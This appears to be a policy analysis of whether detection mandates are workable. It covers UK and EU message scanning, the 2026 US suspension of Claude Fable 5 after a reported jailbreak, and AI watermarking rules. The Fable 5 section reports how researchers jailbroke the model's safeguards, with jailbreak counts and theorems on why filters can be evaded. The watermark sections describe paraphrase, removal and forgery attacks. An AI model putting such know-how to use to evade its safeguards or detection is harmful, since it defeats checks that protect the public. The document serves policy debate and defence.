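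The standards also do not guarantee a particular accuracy. Under Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology Annex 10* (2026), the draft it sent to the government in May, assessors give each answer from a developer five points for robust evidence, one for evidence with notable limitations and none for missing or misleading evidence. A product needs 80 percent of the available points on performance testing and 60 percent overall. The developer must measure its false positive rate, but the draft sets no maximum. Britain's National Crime Agency asked for a set ratio of illegal to innocent material in the test data. Ofcom declined to set one, although it expects the tools to process mostly innocent content.

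The Secretary of State took the first step on 4 September 2026 by publishing the *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026). Ofcom does not appear to have accredited any product or issued any notice since. Its latest move, set out in *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026), dated 16 November, was to strengthen its general rules for sites and apps. It had consulted on extending image matching to more services through its codes of practice, but the Act bars the codes from recommending such technology for private messages, which only a notice can cover.

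### The EU drops encrypted messages

In May 2022, the European Commission proposed a regulation on child sexual abuse that would have let authorities issue *detection orders* requiring a service to search its users' messages for known and new abuse images and for grooming. The draft also covered end-to-end encrypted content, which would have been searched through client-side scanning (Rudl 2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*).

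The European Parliament rejected this in November 2023. It wanted to exempt encrypted messages, and to allow detection orders only with a judge's approval, for a limited time and as a last resort. The Council, which represents national governments, took two more years to agree on a position. In 2024 Belgium proposed that users who did not consent to scanning should lose the ability to send pictures and links, but too few governments supported it. On 26 November 2025 the Council adopted a position without mandatory scanning. Opponents quoted by Tsai objected that it still put pressure on services to scan "voluntarily".

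By June 2026 negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted content out of the regulation, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). According to Meister (2026), in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, the remaining dispute is whether services may choose to scan all their users or must scan only suspects. A temporary law, renewed in July after the previous one had lapsed, allows voluntary scanning of unencrypted messages until 3 April 2028.

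According to a German diplomatic cable of 18 November, at least nine governments favour voluntary searches for known images, new images and grooming. Parliament's negotiators want searches for known images only, aimed at specific users and approved in advance. The governments' ambassadors had a new mandate on their agenda for 2 December, and the next negotiating round falls on 8 December. On the eve of the ambassadors' meeting, *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026) publicised an open letter from nearly 600 scientists against indiscriminate scanning. Breyer is a former member of the Parliament who campaigns against the regulation.

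Limiting scanning to suspects, as Parliament wants, makes statistical sense. If one in a thousand of the suspects' photos showed abuse, instead of one in a million, about half the photos flagged by the classifier in the WhatsApp example would show abuse. The limit would help most with detecting new images, which Parliament wants to exclude from scanning. Matching photos against a good list of known images is accurate enough to use on everyone, so the argument for limiting it to suspects is privacy.

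### Separate verdicts

A duty to match photos against a list of confirmed abuse images is workable on unencrypted services, where many companies already do it by choice. It is also possible on encrypted apps and would probably stop a good deal of careless sharing there, but it would be workable only if the law fixed what the list may contain, required several independent bodies to approve each entry, and let outsiders check those approvals. Ofcom's draft standards cover test data and software security, but not who may add an entry. The British power, as it stood in December 2026, was therefore not workable for encrypted apps, mainly because the scanner could be used for other purposes.

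A duty to run classifiers over everyone's private messages and report what they flag is possible but unlikely to help, because investigators would have to find a few thousand real cases among millions of false alarms. Lord Parkinson promised that accredited technology would detect "only" child abuse content. Taken literally, that would make the duty impossible to meet, since every classifier makes some mistakes. A classifier that warns a child and lets the child decide whether to report is much more promising, because no moderators have to read innocent chats and a false alarm only briefly annoys the child.

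Both kinds of scanning avoid the contradiction of demanding exceptional access that weakens nobody's security. A stolen access key can open years of recorded conversations, while someone who corrupts a scanning list can search only messages sent afterwards. But exceptional access targets fewer people, because a judge has to name a suspect before police read anything, whereas a general scanning order covers every user.

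## The demand that Claude Fable 5 resist every jailbreak

Ofcom's standards for scanning tools allow for classifier errors. In June 2026 the US government came close to requiring perfect safeguards for an AI model. It forced the model off the market because researchers had got past its safeguards, and some officials wanted safeguards nobody could get past.

The American developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June together with Claude Mythos 5, which runs on the same underlying model but has fewer safeguards. Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted organisations defending software against attack. Anyone could use Fable 5, but Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reports that classifiers blocked its answers in risky areas such as hacking and biology, and that a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered most of those requests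 instead. In April, Anthropic had decided that an earlier Mythos model was too good at finding software flaws for general release. By its own reasoning, it could offer Fable 5 to the public only if the safeguards held.

### The order of 12 June

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told the government that its researchers had found a jailbreak. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning. At 1 p.m. on Friday, according to a source at Anthropic, officials gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw both models, citing a "national security threat" that they did not describe.

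Anthropic kept the models running, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, the letter put both models under export controls, so Anthropic needed a licence to supply them to anyone abroad or any foreign person in the United States. By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had cut off all its customers.

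The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The conditions for lifting the order therefore depended on what officials said, and their accounts differed. David Sacks, a presidential adviser, wrote on 13 June that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the reported bypass or withdraw the model, and wanted to lift the controls once the company had patched it (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). Another official said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks. A third complained that Anthropic had released Fable 5 knowing a jailbreak could happen, which is an objection to any jailbreak. On 17 June officials told WIRED that it must not be possible to circumvent the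 safeguards.

A company can patch one bypass, and it can wait a few weeks, but it may be unable to meet the strictest version of the demand, that nobody ever get past the safeguards.

### What the two sides argued

The government's best argument came from Anthropic's own conduct. If the unguarded model was too dangerous to release and someone could remove the guards, then the released model was dangerous too. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* makes this point and adds that risks of that size could prompt government intervention in other technologies. Independent testers also found flaws in the guards. Xander Davies of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, wrote on launch day that his team had built a jailbreak for single questions within hours. In two more days of work, they extended it so that the model would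 sometimes carry out several malicious steps in a row, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

Officials also said they had lost trust in the company. On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order asking developers to voluntarily show the government new models 30 days before release. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports that officials had nonetheless told Anthropic this release would be the order's first test case. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had announced the release date several times and the government had not objected. The two sides also disagree about what happened on Friday's calls, including whether Anthropic refused to fix anything.

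Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was trivial because it had led Fable 5 to identify a few minor, known software flaws that other public models could find without any jailbreak. The company said that recalling a model over one narrow bypass would, if regulators did the same to every developer, essentially halt new frontier releases. But it said it favoured a government power to block unsafe releases under a transparent statutory process.

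Most outside security specialists who commented publicly agreed with Anthropic on the facts. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read a copy of Amazon's report that Anthropic gave her. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* quotes her as saying that the researchers had obtained the help with finding and fixing bugs that defenders need every day. Alex Stamos, another well-known specialist, told Axios that the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* describes a letter in which more than 100 experts and executives asked the government to lift the controls. The signers pointed out that many security workers had mocked Fable 5 on launch day for refusing too much.

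The dispute was partly about what counts as a jailbreak. Amazon found one if the term covers anything that makes a model do what its safeguards should have refused, but probably not if a jailbreak must also give an attacker something new. The same ambiguity had already come up that week, when a hacker announced a jailbreak of Fable 5 and Anthropic said it was not a real one, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

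### Why nobody can promise zero jailbreaks

There are too many possible prompts to test a model against every jailbreak. A typical model reads text as a sequence of fragments called tokens, from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000. That makes about 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of only 100 tokens, and users can write prompts thousands of times longer. Anthropic, two governments and several outside groups attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch, but they could try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. Enough failed attacks can support a modest claim about safety, but they can't show that no jailbreak will ever work.

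Test results also depend on who does the testing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's classifiers for blocking questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Outsiders who were offered rewards for breaking one version sent it 569,000 queries and found five serious holes, but no single jailbreak that got full answers to all the target questions. More expert attackers, working outside the reward programme with automated tools, then found universal jailbreaks for the same version.

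A stricter classifier would catch more attacks, but like the school's essay detector, it can be certain of catching them all only by flagging everything. Better engineering eases the tradeoff between missed attacks and wrong refusals. An earlier Anthropic system refused 0.38 percent of ordinary traffic, while the final system from Cunningham and colleagues flagged 0.05 percent and resisted attacks better. On a service with ten million exchanges a day, that would cut daily refusals from 38,000 to 5,000. Testers spent over 1,700 hours on the new system without finding a universal jailbreak, but Cunningham and colleagues write that "no defenses are perfectly robust".

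Hacking is harder for classifiers to handle than nerve gas, because defenders do much the same things as attackers. A hospital's security team and a ransomware gang might both ask a model to find the flaws in the same program, in the same words. A classifier that reads only the words cannot allow one request and block the other. In a post about Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic writes that the difference lies in who is doing the work and with what authorisation. So a developer cannot meet a demand to stop all misuse and still serve defenders unless it also checks who its users are.

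#### What the theorems rule out

Computer scientists have also looked for limits that hold however good the engineering gets. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study a filter that reads each prompt before the model does. The filter has to let ordinary prompts through. They prove that there are models for which no such filter works, because an attacker can write harmful prompts that the filter cannot tell from innocent ones. The proof needs four assumptions:

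- "Time-lock puzzles" exist. These are messages that anyone can seal quickly but nobody can open without a set amount of computing. Cryptographers have good candidates, but their security rests on unproved assumptions.
- The filter runs much faster than the model. This is realistic, because a filter as powerful as the model would cost about as much to run, and someone would then have to make sure that the filter was safe.
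- The filter cannot see the model's internal workings.
- The model can be one that somebody designed to defeat the filter. Ball and colleagues concede that theirs behaves in a contrived way.

A companion theorem covers filters that read the model's answers. It applies even to filters with more computing power than the model, but it assumes a kind of harm that is very hard to recognise in the text. The paper's example of harm a reader could miss is a business plan that quietly excludes certain customers.

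These theorems rule out a fast external filter that is guaranteed to protect every possible model. They do not show that Fable 5's safeguards must fail. Anthropic also trains the model to decline dangerous requests, and the system that Cunningham and colleagues built reads the model's internal activity, which the theorem assumes a filter cannot do. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety has to come partly from inside the model, but no theorem shows that internal methods succeed.

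An older paper, *LLM Censorship* (2023), reached a similar result by a different argument. It shows that judging a text by its meaning can be undecidable, meaning no program gives the right answer in every case. It also points out that several permissible answers can be combined into an impermissible one. Again, the proof concerns getting every case right, and a law could instead require getting most of them right.

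#### The practical record

No proof shows that an unbreakable Fable 5 cannot exist. The case against expecting one rests on experience. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that his team broke every system it tested, though for some models the time needed rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. He found little relation between a model's capability and its resistance to jailbreaks, and credits the gains to developers' effort. In *One jailbreak made headlines* (2026), the security company 0DIN reports the number of working jailbreaks it found in three successive Anthropic models: 130 in Claude Opus 4.7, 91 in Opus 4.8 and 11 in Fable 5. The order cut 0DIN's testing of Fable 5 short, so 11 is a minimum.

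As of December 2026, the demand for "no jailbreaks" is impossible to meet as written because there is no known method for doing so. Judging by the numbers, making jailbreaks rarer and harder seems quite achievable.

### The ban on foreign users

The order had a second problem, unrelated to jailbreaks. It barred every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, the company could comply only by blocking everyone, including Americans.

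An AI developer could collect the missing information by checking identity documents, as banks do, though checking hundreds of millions of people would be slow and intrusive. Even then, the ban would have been poorly targeted. American criminals would have kept their access, and a foreign intelligence service could have borrowed or stolen an American's account. Security teams in allied countries would have lost a tool they used for defence. Senator Mark Warner, who accepts that some AI models may need export restrictions, told CyberScoop that such decisions should rest on clear rules and consistent standards.

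### What replaced the demand

The government restored access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies on 26 June. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Fable 5 still could not resist every jailbreak. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) repeats that this is probably impossible for any AI model, and describes what the company had done and promised instead.

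Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 percent of cases. The company says that in the remaining cases, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. But the classifier also flags more innocent requests during routine coding and debugging. When it flags a request, Fable 5 tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were very strong.

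Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before release. It will report significant jailbreaks to the government and set aside staff and computing power for joint research.

It also promised a shared scale for judging how bad a jailbreak is, which it is developing with Microsoft, Google, Amazon (whose report set off the crisis) and others. A draft scores each jailbreak on four axes.

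| Axis | What it measures | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Output that speeds up even experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many different tasks or targets it works on | One technique that works on many |
| Ease of weaponization | The effort needed to turn it into an attack | Little skill and few retries |
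| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can learn it | A technique that is already public |

The sum of the scores gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may use their judgement to raise the level but not to lower it. A jailbreak that scores zero on capability gain stays at CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw just before then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell.

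### How much harm these measures prevent

The relevant harm is a break-in that the attacker could not have managed without Fable 5. Anthropic gave eight other models the hardest task in Amazon's report, writing code that shows how to exploit a flaw. All eight produced the same demonstration, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the experts' open letter made the same point about rival models.

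The new classifier prevents very few attacks because attackers can easily get the same help elsewhere. Suppose 1,000 attackers want help of the kind in Amazon's report, and 100 of them try the reported technique on Fable 5. The classifier stops 99. If 95 of those turn to a weaker model that gives the same help, the classifier has prevented four attacks in 1,000. All of these figures except the 99 percent are invented, but the total is low because switching models is easy. The classifier also annoys programmers when it interrupts their debugging, and Anthropic's announcement gives no figure for how often that happens. Blocking this one technique got the model back on the market, but as a safety measure it was feasible and unlikely to help.

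Stopping an attacker matters more for skills that only a Mythos-class model has, because the attacker has no easy substitute. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. But the 99 percent figure measures resistance to one known technique that did not reach those skills, so it doesn't show how well the safeguards protect them. AISI's two days of work are better evidence of that, and a reason for more testing by skilled outsiders.

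Early government testing therefore looks like the most useful part of the settlement, because it can find holes before attackers have access, as it has in the past. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes universal jailbreaks that government testers discovered and that the company used to improve its filters. But the arrangement is voluntary, and it depends on somebody in government acting sensibly on the findings. In June the department that houses CAISI issued an order that most outside experts thought was out of proportion to the evidence.

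The severity scale might help with that. If it had existed in June and the government had accepted Anthropic's tests, Amazon's finding would have scored CJS-0. The companies drafting the scale gain from low scores, though, which is a reason for some caution. The scale measures capability gain against what other models can do at the time, so a jailbreak of one company's model counts for less as its rivals' models become more dangerous. Each developer could then excuse its own jailbreaks by pointing to everyone else's. An independent scorer, perhaps CAISI, could watch for this by also tracking what all the public models together let an attacker do.

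Since the relaunch, Anthropic has opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit jailbreaks of Fable 5. It has also announced improvements to the model's biology safeguards and published the draft scale and a detailed list of what the classifiers should block. The list shows that the classifiers still refuse a large share of low-risk security work as a safety margin. When Fable 5 came back, nobody had found a universal jailbreak, though Anthropic had already said that someone probably would. The public could follow how well the safeguards hold up if the company regularly published how many jailbreaks it had confirmed at each level, how long each took to fix, and how many harmless requests the classifiers refused.

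The government could have set a requirement that a developer can meet and a tester can check, such as "Before release, the developer shall give government testers 30 days with the model. The developer may release it only if 200 hours of expert work does not uncover a universal jailbreak that unlocks hacking skills no other public model offers. If such a jailbreak is found later, the developer shall fix it within seven days." The 200-hour figure is arbitrary, and officials could raise it as defences improve, much as Congress set exhaust limits that carmakers had to improve their cars to meet. A determined attacker with more time would still sometimes succeed, so the rule also needs the duty to fix.

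## Marking AI-generated content under EU and California law

The EU's duty to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video leaves a good deal of room for failure, whereas the officials who wanted Claude Fable 5 to resist every jailbreak left none. Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires the marks to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable only as far as feasible. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to older ones since 2 December.

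### What the EU asks of providers

In guidelines of 20 July, the European Commission (2026) explained what it means by the four qualities:

- *Effective*: people can use the provider's marks and detector to tell its AI output from other content.
- *Reliable*: the detector gives accurate answers about content that nobody has altered.
- *Robust*: the detector still works after ordinary changes, such as compression, and after deliberate attacks.
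- *Interoperable*: marks and detectors work across different companies' systems.

A method is feasible if companies can build it with existing technology, so no provider has to adopt one that is still being researched. Providers must, however, improve their marks as accepted practice improves. The standard of feasibility is the same for everyone, so a start-up cannot argue that it has too few engineers, though any provider can point to the cost of a method.

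A provider that marks its output but offers no way to detect the marks breaks the rule. The guidelines exclude source code, single words, image captions and messages between machines that no person reads. The Act itself exempts systems that only help with standard editing, such as correcting spelling. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), the final guidelines treat translation as standard editing too.

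The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* is much more specific. Its signatories put both signed metadata and an invisible watermark on pictures, sound, video and documents. Free-form text cannot carry metadata because anyone can copy it without the file around it. Signatories must therefore add only a watermark to such text, and only when it is longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 English words.

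Signatories must also offer a free detection tool, which must be open to the public if the content could reach them. The one exception is that a signatory may let only regulators, journalists, researchers and other verified experts use its text watermark detector while text detection remains unreliable. The Code sets no maximum error rate. Signatories test their own systems, using their own benchmarks until common ones exist, and national authorities can review the results.

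About 190 organisations have signed the Code, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic. The Commission judged it adequate on 8 July (Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri, 2026, *Watermarking*). Signing makes it easier to show compliance. A provider that chooses other methods must explain and document them itself, and may get more questions from regulators.

### California's version

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), or SB 942, covers images, video and audio. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* points out that the law's definition of a generative system includes text generators, but its duties do not extend to text. A provider whose system has more than a million monthly visitors or users must put a "latent disclosure", or hidden record, in every item the system creates. The record must contain the provider's name, the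 system and its version, the time and a unique identifier, and it must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent it is technically feasible". The provider must also offer users a visible label and give the public a free tool that reads the hidden records. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

The 2025 amendment that postponed these duties to August 2026 also added new ones. From January 2027, social networks, search engines and file-sharing sites with more than two million monthly users must look for marks in standard formats and show users what they find, and they may not knowingly remove the marks. Sites that host AI models for download may not knowingly offer a generator that leaves out the hidden record. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must ensure that the devices embed a similar record in photographs by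 default, so that genuine pictures have one as well.

Legislators have since changed the law again through SB 1000, which became law on 30 September, according to CalMatters (2026). The August version of the bill dropped the million-user threshold and the visible label, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). A June analysis by the California Assembly shows that the bill also renamed the detection tool a "disclosure verification tool". The new name is more accurate because the tool reads only the marks of one company's systems. If it finds nothing, the picture may still have come from another generator.

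### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time. It computes how likely each possible next token is, then uses a random number to choose one. After "The weather today was cold and", for example, "grey" and "overcast" might do equally well. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that with a watermark, the random number comes from a secret key and the previous few words. Anyone with the key can later recompute those numbers and check whether the text follows them.

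Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, a method that Google DeepMind developed and has used in Gemini since 2024. The model draws several candidate tokens from its list of likely next tokens. A formula computes a score for each candidate from a key and the preceding tokens, and the candidates go through a knockout tournament in which the higher score wins. A detector computes the same scores for a finished text and averages them, and the average is slightly higher in marked text than chance would produce. Since every candidate comes from the model's own list, the watermark never forces the model to use an odd word.

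A simplified example shows how much text a detector needs. Suppose that every open choice is between two equally good words, and that the key determines which one the model uses. A person writing without the key would choose the same word half the time by chance.

Now suppose an editor replaces 40 percent of the model's choices. Half of the replacements still agree by luck, so agreement falls from 100 percent to 80 percent. If the text contains *n* choices and a share *a* of them agree with the key, the result lies this many standard deviations from chance:

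(2*a* − 1) × √*n*

A standard deviation is how far a count typically strays from its average by luck alone. If 160 of 200 choices agree, when chance would give about 100, the formula gives 8.5 standard deviations, and the odds of an unmarked text scoring that high are far below one in a trillion. If 16 of 20 choices agree, when chance would give 10, the result is only 2.7 standard deviations. An unmarked text scores that high about once in 170 tries, so a school that checked 1,000 short answers by honest students would make about six false accusations.

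The distance grows with the square root of the number of choices, so a detector needs four times as many choices to double it.

### Why some text is hard to mark

In a real text, most words are not open choices. Anthropic's example is a sentence about Isaac Newton's *Principia*, where the next word has to be "Mathematica". If only one word in ten of a 200-word factual paragraph is open, the detector has 20 choices to examine, as in the weak case above. Short messages also contain too few open choices.

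Detection works even less well on proofread text. Suppose a student writes 1,000 words and a chatbot replaces 20 of them with words that match the watermark key. The detector cannot identify which words came from the chatbot, so it counts all of them. The 20 replacements match the key, and so do about 490 of the student's remaining 980 words. The total of about 510 is 0.6 standard deviations above the 500 expected by chance, which is too small a difference to indicate a watermark.

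Computer code often has to be exact, which leaves few free choices, and Anthropic does not apply the watermark where only one answer is right. Comments within the code can still carry some of it. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026) notes that an earlier scheme can mark text with very little choice per word, but the mark survives only if a large enough block stays completely unchanged. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, therefore goes a little too far in calling such text "fundamentally unwatermarkable".

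Editing also damages a real watermark more than the simplified one. Each token's score depends on the four tokens before it, so changing one token spoils up to five scores. Delbianco and colleagues show that if an editor replaces a share *δ* of the tokens at random, (1 − *δ*)⁵ of the signal remains. Replacing one token in ten leaves 59 percent of the signal. The length a detector needs grows with the inverse square of the remaining share, so the text must be almost three times as long to give equally good evidence.

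Delbianco and colleagues also simulated a simple version of the tournament. They let the detector return "inconclusive" and set it to wrongly confirm a mark in 1 percent of unmarked texts. When they replaced a tenth of the tokens in marked texts 200 tokens long, the detector confirmed the mark in 24 percent of them and was inconclusive on two-thirds. At 3,200 tokens, it confirmed the mark in about 90 percent. The Code's marking duty begins at 200 tokens, which is often too few to find the mark.

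In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) tested Google's published watermarking software on two open-weight models, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. With the threshold set to flag 1 percent of unmarked text, the detector found the watermark in 39 percent of marked 200-token prose passages and 56 to 59 percent of 400-token ones. On code it did barely better than guessing. They used a basic detector, and a trained one might do better. Nobody outside Anthropic knows which settings Claude uses.

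### Marks on pictures and files

Pictures have far more room for a watermark. A 1,000-by-1,000 picture has a million pixels, and a generator can make each one very slightly lighter or darker according to a key. If only 51 percent of the pixels still match the key after compression, the formula gives 0.02 × 1,000, or 20 standard deviations. Real image watermarks are more complicated, partly because cropping or rotating a picture moves its pixels, but engineers can design for these changes. Sound and video also contain a lot of data. The United Nations University notes that Google uses the SynthID name for marks on text, photos, audio and video, while Anthropic marks no sound or video because Claude doesn't generate any.

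Claude also attaches content credentials to the PNG and JPEG files it makes, and Anthropic offers a free checker that reads them. A valid credential is much stronger evidence than a watermark score, but credentials are much easier to lose than watermarks.

| Mark | Where it is | Who can read it | What usually destroys it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text watermark | In the choice of words | Whoever has the key or access to a detector | Heavy rewriting, translation, mixing with other text |
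| Image watermark | In the pixels | Usually the provider's own detector | Severe distortion or deliberate removal |
| Content credential | In the file's metadata | Anyone with a C2PA reader | A screenshot, re-saving or a change of format |

An image's watermark and its credential make up for each other's weaknesses, because the watermark is in the pixels and usually survives a screenshot, which removes the credential.

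### Removing and forging marks

According to the research that Nemecek and colleagues review, light editing leaves a text watermark mostly intact, paraphrasing by a second model weakens it greatly, and translation removes it. The survey of security threats reports that one paraphrasing attack removed nearly all watermarks that steer word choice. In 2023, Zhao and colleagues removed several published image watermarks while leaving the pictures looking much the same.

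CREATe, a copyright research centre in Glasgow, recounts that days after Anthropic announced Claude's watermark, the developer Guillaume Meyer released a tool that he said would remove it. He denied that he meant to help fraudsters. More than 10,000 people bookmarked the tool on the software site GitHub within a week, although no one had published evidence that it worked.

There is also a theorem about how far better engineering could go. Hanlin Zhang and colleagues proved in 2023 that "strong" watermarks are impossible in general. A strong watermark is one that no attacker with realistic computing power can remove without making the content worse. The proof assumes that the attacker can do two things:

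- judge whether an altered version is as good as the original
- make small alterations that keep the quality often enough, and that can eventually lead to most of the other good versions.

A detector with few false alarms must treat most good answers to a request as unmarked, or it would often flag answers that people wrote themselves. So an attacker who can change a marked answer enough while keeping it good will almost certainly reach one that the detector doesn't flag.

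These assumptions are realistic for a student's essay, but less so for a text whose quality the attacker cannot judge, such as a legal opinion in a foreign language. The theorem also does not show that the attack takes little effort or that most people would bother.

People can also forge marks. Someone can put a provider's mark on content its system did not make, or edit marked text to make it offensive and then blame the provider. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* cites research by Pang and colleagues showing that robust watermarks are easier to exploit in this way. A robust mark also survives malicious edits, so a law that demands more robustness makes a positive result less reliable evidence of what the AI wrote.

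### Four words and two kinds of content

The verdict on the marking duty depends on which of its words a person has in mind, and on the medium.

| Wording | Pictures, sound and video | Free-form text |
|---|---|---|
| "Mark" | Workable if platforms show the mark | Possible, but unlikely to help much |
| "Robust" | Workable against ordinary handling, impossible against every attacker | Possible against light editing, no known method against full rewriting |
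| "Interoperable" | Workable for credentials, unsettled for watermarks | Possible with an agreed standard, but false alarms add up |
| "Detectable by the public" | Workable | Possible, but with many errors |

Marking a picture is easy, but the mark does nothing if nobody checks it. In a hypothetical example, people see misleading AI-made pictures on 1,000 occasions. In 600 of these, the picture came from a generator that marks its output, and in 450 the mark is still readable. If viewers have to upload the picture to a checker and one in 100 does so, the marks inform four or five people. If the platform checks every picture and shows the result, they could inform up to 450. This gap is so large that it would remain under most plausible figures.

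The EU's marking rule therefore depends heavily on platforms, which Article 50(2) does not bind. The Code only encourages signatories who run platforms to preserve metadata. From January, California's law will require platforms to look for marks in standard formats and show them, which makes its wording better than the EU's for pictures. The smallest useful change to the EU rule would be to add the same duty.

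The feasibility clause also requires more for images than for text. Some image watermarks survive compression and resizing, so a provider that attached only metadata to its pictures could hardly claim that nothing better was feasible. No one has a text watermark that survives a full rewrite, so the clause excuses providers from achieving one. Without it, a duty to make text marks robust would be impossible to meet. The Code, for example, lists paraphrasing and repeated translation among the "typical processing operations" that signatories' marks should survive, which would be infeasible for text without the qualifier "to the extent technically feasible".

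California's word "permanent" has the same weakness. No known image mark is permanent, and the theorem is a reason to doubt that one could be. The law also accepts marks that are "extraordinarily difficult to remove". That is still a high standard, but the phrase "to the extent it is technically feasible" lowers it to what good engineers can do. A court would have to decide how hard removal must be.

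Interoperability depends mostly on agreement between companies. Any C2PA reader can read any company's credentials, but each provider's text watermark has its own key. By 2 February 2027, signatories must connect their watermark detectors in some way, for example through a common method for sending queries, a jointly run detector, or a public "signpost" in the content that shows which detector to use.

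The choice between a signpost and a joint search matters because every extra detector adds false alarms. Suppose 20 providers each run a text detector that wrongly flags 1 percent of unmarked texts. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one flags a given unmarked text is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent. A signpost avoids this by sending each text to one detector, but someone could strip it more easily than a watermark, and text has little room for it. In a joint search, each provider has to set a much stricter threshold to limit false alarms, and will then miss more short texts.

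Public access to detectors conflicts with robustness, because an attacker who can use a detector freely can keep changing a file until the mark no longer shows. The Code suggests limits on the number of queries, and California lets providers restrict access to protect their systems. With such limits, public detectors for pictures are workable. According to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Anthropic currently offers its text detector only to eligible organisations, such as regulators, researchers and fact-checkers. This is sensible given the error rates, but it means that ordinary readers cannot use the detector to check an email or a product review. The Commission's stated aim was to let people distinguish AI content from other content, but for text, as of December 2026, the duty mostly serves experts.

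### The case against marking

Critics argue that the rules affect honest users more than fraudsters. A fraudster can use an open-weight model and switch off its watermark, while someone who openly uses Claude to polish an email gets a mark. California's rule for sites that host models will make unmarked generators a little harder to find, but copies already exist all over the world. If people come to expect marks, a fake without one may look more genuine. Anthropic warns that unmarked text may still involve AI, but few readers will see the warning.

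False accusations are a more serious objection, at least for text. Suppose a teacher checks 1,000 answers of about 200 tokens each, and a chatbot that uses watermarks wrote 50 of them. With the error rates that Nemecek and colleagues measured, the detector would flag about 20 of the 50 and about 10 of the 950 honest answers, so one accusation in three would be wrong.

Even a correct result can mislead, because Claude's mark shows that Claude probably processed the text, not that Claude wrote it. Anthropic marks translations, although the EU exempts them, because Claude chooses every word. Someone who writes an essay in Turkish and has Claude translate it into English could therefore be accused of having AI write it. OpenAI raised a similar concern in 2024 when it explained why it had not released a text watermark it had built, saying the burden could fall unevenly on people who write in a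 second language.

The simulation paper proposes a partial remedy. A detector should report one of three results (supported, not supported or inconclusive), with a separate limit on each kind of error, and should never give a "probability that AI wrote this". The paper also shows why providers have to test on edited text. When the detector's limits were set using clean text and 15 percent of the tokens were then replaced, it wrongly reported "not supported" for 80 to almost 100 percent of marked documents. A law could require providers to publish results of this kind by text length and amount of editing, which would cost them little.

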